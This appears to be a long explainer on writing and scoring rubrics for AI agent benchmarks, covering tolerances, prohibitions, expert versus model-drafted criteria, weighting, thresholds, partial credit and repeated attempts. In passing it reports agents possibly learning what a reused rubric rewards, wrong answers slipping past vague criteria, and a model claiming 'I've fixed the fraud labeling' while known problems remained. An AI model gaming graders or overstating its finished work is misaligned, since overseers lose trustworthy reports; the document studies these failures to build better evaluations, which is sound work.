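Numbers need tolerances. For ratios in a credit analysis, Deng and colleagues accept rounding differences below 0.5 percentage points, or a different convention if it is valid and the report states it. An overly strict check can reject correct answers. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some results were impossible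 to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. These changes were made together, so the share of the gain due to the tolerance is unknown. A tolerance can also be too loose. If criterion 3 allowed an error of 5%, an agent could ignore the early-payment discount and still pass. Ledger amounts are exact, so a tolerance of one cent is enough for that criterion.

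Finally, the author adds prohibitions for plausible errors. The financial-statement rubric in *FinEvo-Bench* has seven conditions that count against a report, including inventing a figure, filling a gap in the accounts with an unsupported estimate and promising that the bank will approve the loan. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) also has negative criteria, and the model that drafts the rubric assigns each one a severity level. These rubrics depart from the advice to phrase everything positively, with some reason, because "doesn't guarantee approval" is awkward to describe as an action. Criterion 10 in the invoice rubric avoids this problem by describing the required state of the records.

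Prohibitions can overlap with other criteria. In the financial-statement rubric, a report that omits the disclaimer that it isn't a final credit decision loses a point for report quality and also violates a prohibition. Deng and colleagues report the quality score and the number of violations separately, so the omission doesn't count twice in one figure. A rubric author who combined the two would have to choose whether to count the omission as a quality error or a violation. *AgenticFinBench* has an explicit rule that each error counts only once in its combined score.

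Agents also need a fair chance to find out what the criteria require. According to Anthropic, everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. A rubric can still include unstated requirements if a competent person could have known about them. An accountant would look for an approval rule, and the agent can find it in the company's procedure, but nobody could guess an arbitrary file path. Li and colleagues score process criteria only when the agent has the skill file, but they apply completion criteria with or without it. Claude Opus 4.8 met every completion criterion on 40.9% of tasks with the file and 21.7% without it. Some of the failures without the file may concern requirements that the agent had no way to infer.

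### Trying the rubric on good and bad work

Applying a rubric to real work can reveal gaps in it. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user wants a "Total" column added to one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the others. The rubric requires that the column exist, that each total equal the sum of its row, and that the other sheets stay the same. The first attempt uses formulas. The second pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which satisfies the rubric, but the totals won't update when someone corrects a monthly figure. The third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet, so the rubric's writer has to decide whether a formatting change counts as modifying the sheet.

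The author of the invoice rubric can do the same with a few deliberately varied attempts, some acceptable and some not:

| Trial attempt | Acceptable? | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Yes | None |
| Writes to Marlow through its supplier portal, not by email | Yes | None |
| Credits the full \$2,220.00 | No | 3 |
| Posts the credit at 10:02, gets approval at 10:40 | No | 5 |
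| Never asks for approval | No | 4, 5 |
| Takes the April invoice for the duplicate | No | 1, 2, 3, 8 |

Suppose an earlier draft of the rubric required an email to the supplier. It failed the agent that used the portal, although Marlow had received everything it needed. Changing "email" to "message" fixed this. The draft also had the grader look for the invoice number, the evidence and the amount in the approval request, and compare the credit with that request. An agent that skipped the approval but did everything else correctly therefore failed six criteria for one omission. The author had the grader use the case note instead, and added a sentence to the manager's request asking agents to leave one.

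The wrong-invoice attempt meets six of the ten criteria, so a plain count would give it 60%, even though Marlow owes nothing on the April invoice and the whole credit is a mistake. Better wording can't solve this problem, which is one reason designers give criteria different weights or make some of them mandatory.

Wang and colleagues make such trials a formal stage, in which a rubric must give clearly different scores to a professional's document and to deliberately degraded versions of it. The trials matter because omissions are hard to notice when reading a rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates how a wrong answer can pass, either because the rubric has no criterion for the error or because the criterion is too vague to exclude it.

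Revising a rubric after seeing attempts may fit it to the habits of one agent. To avoid this, *DuMateBench* (2026) and *AgenticFinBench* finalize their rubrics before anyone evaluates an agent's output. A rubric can be both revised from trial attempts and finalized before evaluation if the trial attempts are separate from the scored ones. Deng and colleagues had one expert draft each rubric and a second apply it to all six tasks that would share it, checking it against the input files and reference answers. The two experts resolved any conflicts and finalized the rubric before the experiments began.

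Anthropic proposes two tests for a task and its grading. Two experts working independently should agree on whether an attempt passed, and a reference solution known to work should pass every grader.

Wang and colleagues put a number on the first of these. They require two evaluators to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

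where $p_o$ is the share of criteria on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader marks a criterion as met. Suppose two graders agree on 90% of criteria and each marks 80% as met. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Despite the 90% agreement, the rubric would go back for revision. The method lets two AI models take the experts' places, however, and models may share a misreading that a practitioner would catch. Agreement between experts has limits too: they could agree perfectly on whether a report has a table of contents, which says little about whether it deserves to pass.

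Running the reference solution shows that an agent can complete the task and that the graders work. It would have exposed a fault in several tasks from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The instructions told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so an agent that did exactly as instructed failed. However, this test only guards against failing good work. A rubric with no criteria would pass the reference solution and everything else, so the trials also need to include bad work.

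### Expert-written and model-written criteria

Writing criteria by hand takes a lot of time. *FinEvo-Bench* took about 1,200 person-hours for 120 tasks, six for each of 20 kinds of financial work. That is about ten hours per task, but it includes selecting cases, removing personal details, assembling files and preparing reference answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. A model can draft a rubric in seconds, but the draft will have gaps.

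*RubricBench* gives the most direct comparison of model-written and human-written rubrics. It has 1,147 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request and labeled with a human judgment of which answer is better. Models chose between the answers with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with one written by people who hadn't seen the answers. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human choice on 57.3% of pairs without a rubric, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with the human one. For all seven models, agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with the model's own. Generating more criteria didn't help; GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

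Two cases suggest how model-written rubrics go wrong. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3%. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible SQL query into the format of a different database, which isn't feasible. The human rubric rewarded acknowledging this and handling a stated subset, whereas the model's rubric required particular software libraries the user hadn't asked for. Across five methods of generating rubrics, between 54% and 76% of the model's criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be reasonable, but the methods also missed roughly half or more of the human-written criteria.

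These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary agent tasks. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the worse answer looked more impressive or the reasoning contained hidden errors. The items are also single answers, with no files or actions to inspect, and newer models may write better rubrics. Still, other studies suggest a similar problem. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written criteria for medical questions with those of physicians and found the models' more generic. Giving the model rubrics for similar questions as examples made its criteria closer to the physicians' but also more repetitive. The model-generated rubrics in *DuMateBench* contain 2,308 criteria, of which 34% concern whether the work covers every requirement and 12% its readability. Only 6% concern factual correctness and faithfulness to the sources, although another 11% test whether the product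 functions.

A draft rubric seems to miss more when less of the profession's work is public. Wang and colleagues divided their 57 occupations into 30 whose documents are common on the internet, such as research reports, and 27 that rely on regulatory formats or internal conventions. They checked rubrics against standards extracted from documents they had set aside. For the common kinds, rubrics that a model wrote from the task alone covered 89.2% of the standards, about the same as the 90.7% covered by rubrics based on real documents. For the specialized kinds, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%. The comparison somewhat favors the document-based rubrics, because the standards come from the same kinds of document. No practitioner checked whether they were the right standards, either. But the pattern is plausible, because a model's training data includes thousands of market reports and perhaps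 no internal approval forms.

In most recent benchmarks, a model drafts the rubric and people correct it. For *Odysseys*, GPT-5.4 wrote most tasks and their criteria together, and one of the researchers checked every criterion. For *Xpertbench*, a model drafted criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer, experts developed them further, and another expert in the same field reviewed the result line by line.

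The largest record of such corrections comes from *OfficeTown*, where tasks arise in simulated companies and a model drafts the rubrics. In total, 71 experts reviewed candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, or about one for every eight criteria. Either most of the drafted criteria were sound or the reviewers let flawed ones pass. The count excludes missing requirements, which experts could also report. The final benchmark has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. Wei and colleagues link expert feedback to 394 of the tasks, but they adapted tasks and selected criteria afterwards without another round of human review.

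Li and colleagues audited their finished rubrics by having two experts rate 1,611 criteria from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and observability. The average ratings were between 4.4 and 4.6, and the experts were within one point of each other on at least 95% of the criterion ratings. The high averages make this agreement less meaningful, because raters who give almost everything a 4 or a 5 will nearly always be within one point of each other.

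| Benchmark | Source of the criteria | Who drafts | Human check | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinEvo-Bench | Professional procedure and real cases | Expert | Second expert tries the rubric on six tasks | 32 in the financial-statement rubric |
| FinProBench | Documents by practitioners | Model | No independent practitioners | 38 to 49 per task |
| OfficeTown | Task and source materials | Model | 71 experts during construction | About 12 per task |
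| SkillForgeBench | Skill files and paired attempts | Model | Two experts revise the drafts | About 16 per task in the audit |
| Odysseys | Task description and plan | Mostly a model | A researcher checks each criterion | About 6 per task |
| Xpertbench | Task and reference answer | Model, then expert | Second expert reviews each criterion | Mostly 15 to 40 per task |

It is reasonable to have a model draft the rubric and experts correct it, provided that the experts do more than approve the draft. The evidence suggests that they should spend their time on what the draft omits, especially unstated professional rules and requests that an agent ought to question. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for improving rubrics automatically but still recommends that human experts always review the result.

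### One rubric for many tasks

Experts can save time by using the same criteria for several tasks. The six tasks in each *FinEvo-Bench* group share one rubric, even though the companies in the financial-statement group range from a healthy manufacturer to a trader in severe distress. Wang and colleagues take, on average, 64.7% of a task's criteria from a rubric for the whole occupation and write the other 35.3% for that task alone. They estimate that this reduces the work from about four hours per task to about 35 minutes. In the invoice rubric, criteria 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10 could be reused for another supplier's duplicate invoice, while 1, 3, 6 and 8 would need the new supplier's name, invoice numbers or amount.

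Shared criteria don't fit every case. One of the six companies in the financial-statement group supplied accounts for only one year, so no agent could explain how its return on equity had changed. The rubric gives full credit for that criterion when the data make the analysis impossible, but graders can't apply this exemption when the data are available. The exemption keeps agents from losing points because of missing accounts, but it also gives every agent those points without any analysis, which makes scores on that task harder to compare with scores on the others.

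Criteria written for one task can test its particular facts, but they may favor the solution their author had in mind. Each *FinProBench* task has its own rubric, based on a human professional's document for that task. Wang and colleagues concede that a human win under this rubric is close to tautological. They compare people with agents using only occupation-level rubrics, which are drawn from other documents. Under those rubrics, the professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the three agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping confidence intervals on 20 tasks. A rubric writer who works from a single reference solution can reduce the bias by checking whether a different good solution would also meet each criterion.

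Reusing a rubric creates a different problem if agents see their scores, because they may learn what that rubric rewards. Deng and colleagues gave agents feedback on the points they had lost and let them keep notes for later tasks. These agents scored 9 to 19 points higher than agents that started each task afresh. In every harness, the largest improvement was in report quality, which includes clear presentation and labeled sources. Part of the gain surely reflects better work, but only a grader with different criteria could show how much, if any, came from learning the rubric.

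## How do many checks become one score?

After a grader marks every criterion in a rubric, a rule combines the marks into one score. The same marks can produce a near-perfect score or a failing one, depending on the rule.

Take the invented task about the supplier that billed twice. In one trial attempt, the agent found the duplicate invoice, calculated the right refund and told the supplier. But it posted the credit at 10:02 and got the finance manager's approval only at 10:40. The attempt meets nine of the ten criteria and fails criterion 5, which requires approval before posting. Suppose the rubric's author considers this the most serious requirement and gives it 5 of the 20 weight points:

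| | Criterion, shortened | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Note names the duplicate invoice | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | Note cites the shared delivery record | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Refund is \$2,175.60 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | Manager approved that amount | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Approval came before the posting | 5 | No |
| 6 | Exactly one new credit stands | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | Credit matches the note | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | Supplier knows which invoice was wrong | 2 | Yes |
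| 9 | Supplier knows the amount | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | Nothing else changed | 1 | Yes |

### Fractions and thresholds

Let a rubric have $K$ criteria, and let $g_j$ be 1 if the attempt meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The simplest score is the fraction of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_j.$$

The late-approval attempt scores 9/10, or 0.90. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, the weighted fraction is

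$$r_w = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

and the attempt scores 15/20, or 0.75. The weights express the author's view that posting without approval is worse than leaving an amount out of a message. Another author could reasonably give criterion 5 three points, or ten.

To decide from either fraction whether the agent completed the task, evaluators choose a threshold $\tau$ and pass every attempt that scores at least $\tau$. At a threshold of 90%, the late-approval attempt passes on the unweighted fraction and fails on the weighted one. Evaluators call a threshold of 100% all-or-nothing grading. The attempt fails on both fractions at that threshold, because missing any criterion, whatever its weight, is enough to fail.

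Some thresholds are much lower. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores an agent's work from 0 to 10 and counts a task as passed at 60% of the maximum. The trial attempt that credited the wrong invoice met six of the ten criteria, so it would pass with a 60% threshold on the unweighted fraction.

### Mandatory criteria and multiplied scores

A *mandatory criterion* is one whose failure sets the whole score to zero or blocks a pass. If $M$ is the set of mandatory criteria, one way to write the rule is

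$$\text{score} = r_w \times \prod_{j \in M} g_j.$$

If approval before posting is mandatory, the late-approval attempt scores 0.75 × 0 = 0. But the rule sets a score to zero only when an attempt fails a criterion that the author put in $M$. If criterion 5 is the only mandatory one, the wrong-invoice attempt keeps its weighted score of 11/20, or 0.55, and ranks above an attempt that credited the right invoice. To prevent this, the author would have to make criterion 1 mandatory as well.

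Benchmark designers can multiply whole components in the same way. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 tasks, use the formula

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}}).$$

Completion is the weighted fraction of the task's criteria that the agent meets. Safety drops to zero if the agent takes an action that the task forbids, so good work elsewhere can't make up for a violation. Robustness measures recovery from errors that the evaluators deliberately introduce into the agent's tools. It is the share of affected tool types that the agent later uses successfully, or 1 if there were no such errors.

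The main results came from runs without deliberate errors, so every attempt got full marks for robustness. An attempt passes if its score exceeds 0.75, so an agent that broke no rules could pass with a completion score just above (0.75 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 69%. A reader who saw only the pass rates might assume that the agents had finished the work. The leading model also depended on the measure, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 having the highest average score (81.4%) and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest share of tasks passed on all three attempts (70.4%).

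A milder rule gives zero only when a component is zero. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, test whether agents can make a teacher's decisions, such as which of several struggling students needs help. Most of these tasks have a score $D$ for the decision and a score $E$ for the reasoning behind it. If either is zero, the total is zero, so a right decision with no valid reasoning earns nothing. Otherwise the total is $0.55D + 0.45E$. A perfect decision with weak reasoning ($E = 0.1$) still scores 0.595, whereas multiplying $D$ and $E$ would give 0.10.

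### Trees and dependencies

When criteria are in one long list, the parts of the work that need the most criteria dominate the score. *PaperBench* avoids this by arranging its criteria in a tree. In this benchmark, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, an agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write code that reproduces the results. The root of each tree is a requirement such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. Each contribution has its own branch, which divides into narrower requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The trees for the 20 papers have 8,316 of these final requirements, or *leaves*, in total.

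The grader marks each leaf 0 or 1. Every other node $v$ gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it, its children $C(v)$:

$$s(v) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C(v)} w_c\, s(c)}{\sum_{c \in C(v)} w_c}.$$

The calculation runs from the leaves up to the root, and the root's score is the score for the attempt. A contribution with 300 leaves doesn't outweigh one with ten unless the designers give its branch more weight. Starace and colleagues set each weight by hand, based on how important a requirement is relative to its siblings, not how difficult it is.

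The invoice rubric can also be a tree, with the manager's six original wishes as branches. If the branches have equal weight, and so do the criteria within each branch, criterion 5 (approval before posting) is half of one branch and counts for 1/12 of the total. The late-approval attempt fails only that criterion, so it scores 11/12, or 0.92. Criterion 3, the refund amount, is alone on its branch and counts for 1/6. The tree's shape therefore gives the refund amount twice the weight of approval before posting. Nobody decided that it should, and an author who leaves the branches equal may not notice.

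The web research benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) groups steps into checkpoints and reports several partial scores beside the success rate. With the six wishes as checkpoints, the invoice attempt would score 5/6, or 0.83, for the share of checkpoints that are entirely correct. It would score 0.92, as in the tree, for the average fraction correct within each checkpoint, and 0.90 for the share of all steps that are correct.

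Criteria can also depend on each other. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, a criterion counts as failed if any of its prerequisites fails. If the two criteria about posting the credit depended on prior approval, the late-approval attempt would fail three criteria and score 0.70. This makes sense when a later result is worthless without an earlier one. In other cases it counts one mistake several times, which the rewording of the invoice rubric was meant to avoid. In *WebArena-Pro*, dependencies affect only the partial score, because success already requires meeting every criterion.

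Here are both flawed attempts under the main rules:

| Rule | Late approval | Wrong invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction met | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Weighted fraction | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Pass at 60% of criteria | Pass | Pass |
| Pass at 90% of criteria | Pass | Fail |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted fraction, prior approval mandatory | 0 | 0.55 |
| Tree with equal branches | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Branches met in full | 0.83 | 0.50 |

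### Half the points, a fifth of the tasks

The choice of rule matters more on long tasks because they have more checks to fail. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the successor to the OSWorld benchmark of desktop tasks, has 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. In one workflow, an expense claim, the agent has to follow a written guide, fill in an old web portal, match receipts with emails and bank records, take account of a message that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

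Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which the grader compares with the final state of the computer in no fixed order. The designers added partial credit because, under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that makes no progress and one that does most of the work but skips a final verification both score zero.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at launch, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% with a partial score of 48.9%. GPT-5.5 had about the same partial score, 49.5%, but completed only 13.0% of the tasks. These runs used a version of the benchmark from June 2026, and developers have released several stronger models since.

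Failures compound over many checks just as they do over many steps, which explains part of the gap between the two measures. With 27 checks and an independent 95% chance of passing each, an agent's partial score will average 95%, but its chance of passing all 27 is

$$0.95^{27} \approx 0.25.$$

If the chance of passing each check rises to 98%, the partial score goes up by three points and the completion rate rises from 25% to 58%. The same improvement can therefore look small in the partial score and large in the completion rate.

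Real checks aren't independent, and the completion rate depends heavily on how the failures are distributed across attempts. An agent with a partial score of 95% on 27 checks would complete 95% of attempts if all its failures fell on the other 5%, and none if every attempt missed one or two checks. Its completion rate could also be anywhere in between.

In the launch results, passed and failed checks cluster strongly by task. If an agent had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checks, it would finish a task about once in 11 million attempts, but Opus 4.8 finished one in five. Some tasks are easier than others, and a single mistake, such as missing the message that arrives midway through the expense claim, can cause several checks to fail together.

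The same figures give a rough idea of how close the unfinished attempts came to completion. If the completed tasks earned full marks, the others earned an average of (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6), or about 43% of the points. Some surely missed completion by a single mistake.

Completion also fell as tasks got longer. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high. Few of the 108 tasks are that long, so the exact point at which completion reaches zero isn't very informative.

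### What a threshold lets through

The effect of lowering a threshold is easiest to see in *DAYJOB*, by Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI. Professionals created its 130 tasks, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance, from the kind of work they do. They estimate that the average healthcare task would take a professional 13.6 hours and the average finance task 16.6 hours.

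The requests are short, like messages from a colleague. One is just "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M" (a hospital's morbidity and mortality meeting). The remaining information is in a folder of about 20 to 26 files on average, some of them irrelevant, out of date or contradictory. The agent has to work out its role and what to deliver, and nobody answers its questions. It has a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker, but no web search, and can work for up to six hours.

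A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then opens the files the agent produced, recomputes values where necessary and marks each criterion as met or not. The median rubric has 47.5 criteria in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. Some criteria require actions not stated in the request, and others prohibit plausible mistakes. All criteria have equal weight, and an attempt passes only if it meets every one.

In one finance task, an employee is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund and asks whether there is any reason not to send them. The folder has 13 files, including the firm's pricing policy, broker quotes, price files from several sources and two emails. One email contains a screenshot that lists the price of a share called Nerovexa as 261.200 "ZAr", or South African cents. The typed table in the same email has "ZAR", or rand, so the reports value the share at a hundred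 times its real price and show a holding worth about \$260,000 as \$26 million.

The rubric has 20 criteria. Among other things, the agent must notice that the price is in cents, put the overstatement at about \$25.7 million and recommend holding the reports until someone corrects it. It must also find two prices that break the firm's policy on sources and identify manual price entry as a weakness in the firm's controls. One criterion is a prohibition. The agent must not treat another share's stock split as a reason to hold the reports, because that share's price is correct after the split.

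GPT-5.6 Sol found both policy exceptions, which together understate the fund by \$132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It reported finding no other problem that should block the release, so the \$25.7 million error would have stayed in. Scoring by the fraction of criteria met would give this attempt credit for finding the exceptions and for the prohibitions it respected, but the employee would still have had seriously wrong reports.

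Finley and colleagues ran 30 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, five times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 led in both fields:

| Required for a pass | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All but one criterion | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| 90% of criteria | 62.4% | 58.3% |

The same files and verdicts can therefore support either the claim that the agent does a quarter of the work or the claim that it does well over half. For the median configuration, lowering the requirement to 90% raises the pass rate from 0.6% to 6.4% in healthcare and from 2.5% to 10.4% in finance. These rates exclude attempts that ended in an error, including time-outs. Some evaluators count time-outs as failures, which would lower the rates if any attempts timed out. The leaderboard dates from September 2026, before the release of models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and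 GPT-6.2 Astra.

When criteria are unweighted, the extra attempts that pass at a 95% or 90% threshold may have serious flaws. In the fund task, an agent could find the \$25.7 million overstatement but advise sending the reports as soon as someone confirms which currency unit the screen uses. It would fail only the criterion about holding the reports until the price is corrected. It would therefore meet 19 of 20 criteria and pass at 95%, even though following its advice could send the wrong figure to the client.

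A percentage threshold also allows more errors on a longer rubric. At 95%, an attempt at a healthcare task can still pass after missing one to six criteria, depending on the rubric's length. The "all but one" rule allows one miss at any length, but the missed criterion can still be the decisive one.

The order of the agents changes much less than their scores. Opus 5.5 is first at every threshold, and the rankings at 95% closely match the strict ones. Someone could therefore use either rule to choose between agents, at least the stronger ones, but would need to know which criteria an agent's memo missed when deciding whether to send it unread.

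### Severity levels

One way to let small flaws pass while catching serious ones is to grade the criteria by severity. Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, do this for 60 software tasks written by senior engineers. "L7" is a staff-level grade at technology companies. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster", and the agent is supposed to notice risks that the user hasn't mentioned. The 1,287 criteria fall into these groups:

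| Severity | Meaning | Criteria | Blocks a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | The point of the task | 69 | Yes |
| Critical | Missing it sinks the work | 305 | Yes |
| Major | Missing it may sink the work | 632 | No |
| Minor | Worth getting right, rarely decisive | 191 | No |
| Extra credit | Goes beyond the request | 90 | No |

The grader can mark a criterion as passed, partly met or failed, and "partly met" counts as a miss. The software applies the severities afterwards, without giving them to the grader. This prevents the grader from being more lenient on criteria that can fail the whole attempt. It also lets researchers test a different rule on the stored verdicts without regrading.

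More than half of the blocking criteria concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, the user asks the agent to correct a typo in a configuration file. The correction takes one line, but applying it could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic among a company's servers. One criterion is whether the agent warned the user first. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of a faulty fraud dataset than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed. Averaging the criteria would probably have given Opus the higher score.

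As of November 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. The next best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 33.9%, and the lowest-scoring of the 19 models passed 9.4%. With 60 tasks and three attempts at each, the differences among the top three could be due to chance.

These pass rates aren't comparable with those from *DAYJOB*, partly because *sudo L7* has about six criteria per task that can fail an attempt, while *DAYJOB* has around 50. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 74% of attempts with six criteria and 8% with 50. Opus 5.5's higher score on *sudo L7* is therefore weak evidence that it is a better engineer than financial analyst.

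Severity levels depend on good judgment about where to set the cutoff. Heiner and colleagues define a major criterion as one whose failure may ruin the work, yet an attempt that missed every major criterion could still pass. It is therefore useful to report a partial score too, which the benchmark's software can do.

### Progress or completion?

The best argument for partial credit is that a score that counts only full passes can't separate weak agents. In *DAYJOB*, 10 of the 30 configurations never passed a healthcare attempt, so they all score zero, although some may be much closer to useful work than others. A developer who improved one of them would see no change in its score until it fully passed an attempt.

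*AgentBoard* (2024) introduced its progress rate to track small improvements that a success rate misses. In the version used by *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), progress on a task is the share of its subgoals that the agent achieves, and the progress rate is the average over all tasks. To calculate a pass rate, the same framework counts an attempt as a success only if it achieves every subgoal. It also has a measure that takes the best progress from several attempts, so if three attempts achieve 40%, 70% and 50% of the subgoals, the result is 70%. This shows what the agent can do on a good run, but it overstates what a user would get from a single run.

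The argument for full passes is that much work has no value until it is complete. A half-finished expense claim doesn't get anyone reimbursed, and a fund report with one enormous error may be worse than no report. Partial credit can also reward activity that never leads to a result. *PaperBench* gives agents points for code that looks correct, even if it never runs. Starace and colleagues included those points so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. But when they tested a cheaper version that grades only the code, its scores correlated weakly with those on the full benchmark (0.48 for OpenAI's o1).

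Partial scores also depend on how finely the designers divide the easy parts. Suppose the invoice rubric had ten more criteria that every attempt meets, such as opening the ledger and saving the note. The wrong-invoice attempt would score 0.80 instead of 0.60 for the same work, but it would still fail under all-or-nothing grading.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, tried to combine the two approaches. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, where the agent uses internal websites and messages simulated colleagues. Each task has checkpoints worth different numbers of points. With $S_{\text{full}}$ equal to 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, the score is

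$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}.$$

An unfinished task can earn at most half marks. The late-approval attempt, with 15 of 20 points, would score 0.375, and an attempt that met all ten criteria would score 1. The large jump in score for completing a task encourages agents to finish, while the first half of the formula still gives credit for partial progress.

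The combined figure is harder to interpret, however. The best model in the original paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the available points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish. The partial score therefore isn't the share of work done, and reporting the completion rate and the average share of points separately would have been more informative.

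A weakness of full passes is that a single debatable criterion can decide the result. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 100 everyday tasks with all-or-nothing grading. In one, the agent chooses a restaurant that suits a group's budget, schedules and diets. One listing shows a bistro as open, but an email reveals that it is closed for a private event. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name the files that settled the question. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

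The failures are legitimate because the user asked for the files by name and someone checking the recommendation would need them. But a reader who saw a 26% pass rate on this task would probably conclude that the agents couldn't choose a restaurant.

All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that an attempt meets, independently of the others, flawless work with 50 criteria will pass only $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of the time. If the score were the fraction of criteria met, the same work would still average about 99%. Such mistakes do happen in practice, as in *ShellBench*, where human annotators overturned 16 of the 80 failing verdicts they reviewed.

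For most purposes, it makes sense to report a pass rate as the main score, where a task passes if the work meets every criterion needed to make it usable. A partial score reported alongside it would show progress on tasks that don't pass. Publishing the result for each criterion takes little extra work and lets a hospital, a bank or a developer apply its own rule for combining them.

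## How often must an agent succeed, and how many attempts does it take to know?

An agent that attempts the same task several times often passes on some attempts and fails on others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, includes an expense reimbursement task that several models attempted three times each. Qwen scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while Gemini went from 0.10 to 0.70. An evaluator who ran each model only once could have concluded that either was far better than the other.

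### Why results vary between attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely ones. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero makes it choose the most likely token every time, but results still vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this to the computers that run the model. Rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model chooses. One changed token can lead an agent to run a different search, get different results and change its plan.

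Some of the variation comes from outside the agent. Live web pages change, and when another model simulates the customer, its replies differ between attempts.

A single decision can determine whether an attempt passes. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, includes a task in which the agent settles the sale of a truck and has \$10,105.91 left to divide between the customer's operating account and a credit line. The customer wants to keep some of it for payroll but hasn't said how much. Grok 4.7 calculated the remainder correctly in two attempts but handled it differently. In one, it asked for the payroll amount, waited for the answer (\$6,000) and put the rest toward the credit line. In the other, it put everything in the operating account and offered to change this later, so it failed the requirement to get the customer's instruction first. Grok passed this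 task on four of eight attempts.

### At least one success, or all of them

Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of passing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$ and passes $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. The chance of at least one success and the chance of nothing but successes are therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

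With a 75% success rate, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. For ten attempts, the figures are almost 100% and about 6%.

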